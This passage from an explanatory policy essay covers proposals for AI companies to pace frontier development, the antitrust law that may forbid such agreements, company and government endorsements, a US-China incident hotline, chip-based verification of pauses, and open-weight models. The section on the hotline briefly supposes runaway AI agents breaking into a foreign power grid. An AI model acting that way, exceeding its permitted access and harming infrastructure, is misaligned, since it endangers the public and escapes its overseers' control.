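Of the first three options, a voluntary pause carries the least legal risk for a company but is also the least likely to work. Commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause effective, but Felstead observes that they would also be evidence of an illegal agreement between competitors.

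### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, and these usually include agreements to limit output. A pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing when to keep products off the market.

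Courts have good reason to be suspicious when rival companies agree to slow down, because a cartel with no interest in safety would want the same agreement. If five companies agreed to release new models half as often, each could sell its current model at a high margin for longer and spend less on training the next.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company that relied on this could face years of litigation, triple damages, and suits from customers and state attorneys general that federal officials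 cannot stop.

European law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition and trade prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for restricting technical development, even though they had not fixed prices. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

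Article 101 also has an exception for agreements that bring progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave some competition. In 1999 the Commission used it to let manufacturers jointly stop making their least efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. An agreement to withhold models until they pass a safety test resembles the washing-machine case. A general agreement to improve models more slowly is closer to the diesel case and would be harder to defend.

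Companies can test one another's models, report incidents and exchange safety methods without agreeing on timing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's public models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court would view a collective promise to slow capabilities very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. It adds that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, gives only partial protection.

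The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said in 2014 that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model but says it doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines in February 2026 but had published no new version by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical newsletter article.

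Amodei suggested in September that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption by October 7. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the DOJ's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse.

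Neither Congress nor the agencies had publicly granted an exemption by the end of November. The DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance. It can already review a company's plans in advance, but its assurances don't bind private plaintiffs or the states. On November 17 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still inviting contributors to debate whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection.

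Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law made every developer stop at the same capability threshold, they could all stop without conspiring, because each would be obeying the law. Companies can also ask for such a law together, because American antitrust law generally doesn't penalise competitors for jointly petitioning the government.

### What companies have endorsed and what they have signed

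On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). An early version of the request carried 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) later recorded 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

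The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they "don't want a pause", only the option of one. Altman took a similar position that month. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare.

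On September 3, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier developers to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) presented the framework as an addition to government action, needed because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. The legislators proposed no speed limit, threshold or penalty. They also offered the companies no protection from competition law, under which the attorneys general of the legislators' own states could sue.

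Nine days later Amodei published his three-step plan: evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step could involve checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would need to pass specified alignment tests before its developer developed it further. Companies could also jointly limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

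Other chief executives quickly expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that frontier development needed to be paced, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he added the next day that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be worked out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they endorsed "variations" of the plan. Each company then made its own commitments about evaluators. None of the four men promised to limit his company's pace if the others did the same.

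Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint accord at the White House on September 29, but its reported terms don't limit the pace of development either. Besides the four layers of control, they agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the ceremony but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies could use the regular meetings to negotiate a slower pace. But President Trump called the accord only "morally binding", so they would have no legal mandate to cite if somebody sued.

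### Washington, Beijing and a hotline

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

The newspaper's suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China about safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China would be agreeing to slow down with a country that was already using those controls to slow it. Beijing might be more interested in an offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but relaxing them would reduce the American lead that Amodei thinks they protect.

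The US and Chinese governments have taken a smaller step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If runaway agents from one country broke into the other's power grid, a call could keep officials from mistaking the accident for an attack. The hotline wouldn't limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and took nine more years to agree on limits to strategic weapons.

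### How one country could check another

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's idea of a verified pause as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic acknowledges much of this difficulty. It wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the equipment they use has many ordinary uses, and that a country or company that secretly continued could take the lead. Inspection systems for other weapons took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

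Chips are the most promising thing to inspect, because frontier training needs a great many and few factories can make the best ones. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and that the developer keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then rerun small parts of the training to check that the record produced those fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a large secret stock.

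Inspectors would need to examine few chips. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips and secretly uses 200,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 20 at random has about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one from that run. If the run is the 58-day one described earlier, the inspector has time for several visits.

An undeclared data centre is harder to deal with. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200,000 chips would use 300 megawatts, roughly as much as 250,000 American homes. Satellites could probably spot the construction and the power lines. A site with 20,000 chips would be easier to hide, but the same run would take 580 days there. If training efficiency tripled each year, however, an equivalent run would take about 190 days if it started a year later and 65 days if it started two years later. The parties would therefore have to keep lowering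 the number of chips that counted as suspicious.

Pausing large training runs would not stop AI research either. The chips that answer customers' requests can also run AI agents that look for better training methods, and each side could use any methods its agents found as soon as the pause ended. To prevent this, inspectors would have to see what the agents were working on, which neither government is likely to show its rival.

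### Would caution hand China the lead?

The usual objection to restraint by American companies is that China would keep going. Amodei once made this argument, calling even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the United States is and how long its companies would wait.

At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. If every American developer lost six weeks and Chinese developers lost nothing, about a fifth of that lead would disappear. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would set American developers back less at first. By the earlier estimate, they would lose 10 to 15 days of progress per wait, or 40 to 60 days in a year with four new models. If each model doubled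 the speed of research, the four waits would set them back 120 to 180 days, which is most of the lead.

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With a seven-month lead, American companies could take that long without falling behind only if Chinese developers slowed down too or the lead grew first.

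If American developers delayed, their lead over Chinese developers might shrink by less than the length of the delay, because developers who are behind learn from those ahead. Some train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has called for a crackdown on its large-scale use. If a Chinese developer progressed at half its usual speed without new American models to learn from, a four-month American delay would shrink the lead by only two months.

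Export controls could also make it easier to be cautious. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, but it has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. Even if the controls protect the American lead in the short run, they also encourage China to make more of its own chips. Foreign inspectors would find these harder to track than imported chips, which could make a later agreement harder to verify.

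Many precautions don't put the lead at risk. Better protection against theft keeps rivals from taking a model they couldn't build. A company that postpones general release but continues its research loses revenue without necessarily losing capability, and it gives rivals fewer outputs to copy. The objection is strongest against a long halt to training that only one country observes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that supports work on restraint, acknowledges that the trade-offs can make the available options a bad choice overall, even while a significant risk of misaligned AI remains.

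### Open-weight models

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using and modifying the model, whatever its developer later agrees to. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If the companies with the most capable closed models paused, these copies would remain available, and a developer outside the agreement could publish a stronger model at any time.

Restraint protects people from misuse for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. If a company withholds a model that is very good at breaking into hospital software, and an open-weight model can do the same seven months later, hospitals have seven months to repair their systems. The delay is valuable if they get access to the withheld model, or at least to a list of the flaws it finds. If they do nothing with the time, the company has only postponed the attacks.

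Rivals could extend their agreement to cover the publication of model weights, but this would make them look most like a cartel, because open-weight models are often the cheapest competitors to closed companies' models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open-weight models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them. Nadella supported Amodei's call for evaluators but wanted both open and closed models to thrive, without a handful of organisations in control.

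A fairer rule would set the same capability threshold for every model and require the developer of any model above it to show that its safeguards would hold up under the planned form of release. This would be very difficult for developers of open-weight models, since users can often remove safeguards with a little further training, so the rule would come close to a ban on publishing weights above the threshold. Open-weight developers could still compete as they do now with models below it, so the effect on competition would depend largely on where the threshold was set.

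Open-weight models are less of an obstacle to slowing recursive self-improvement. Building a more capable successor takes a good model and a great deal of computing power, which few organisations have. If those organisations slowed down together, they could delay that danger even while older models kept spreading.
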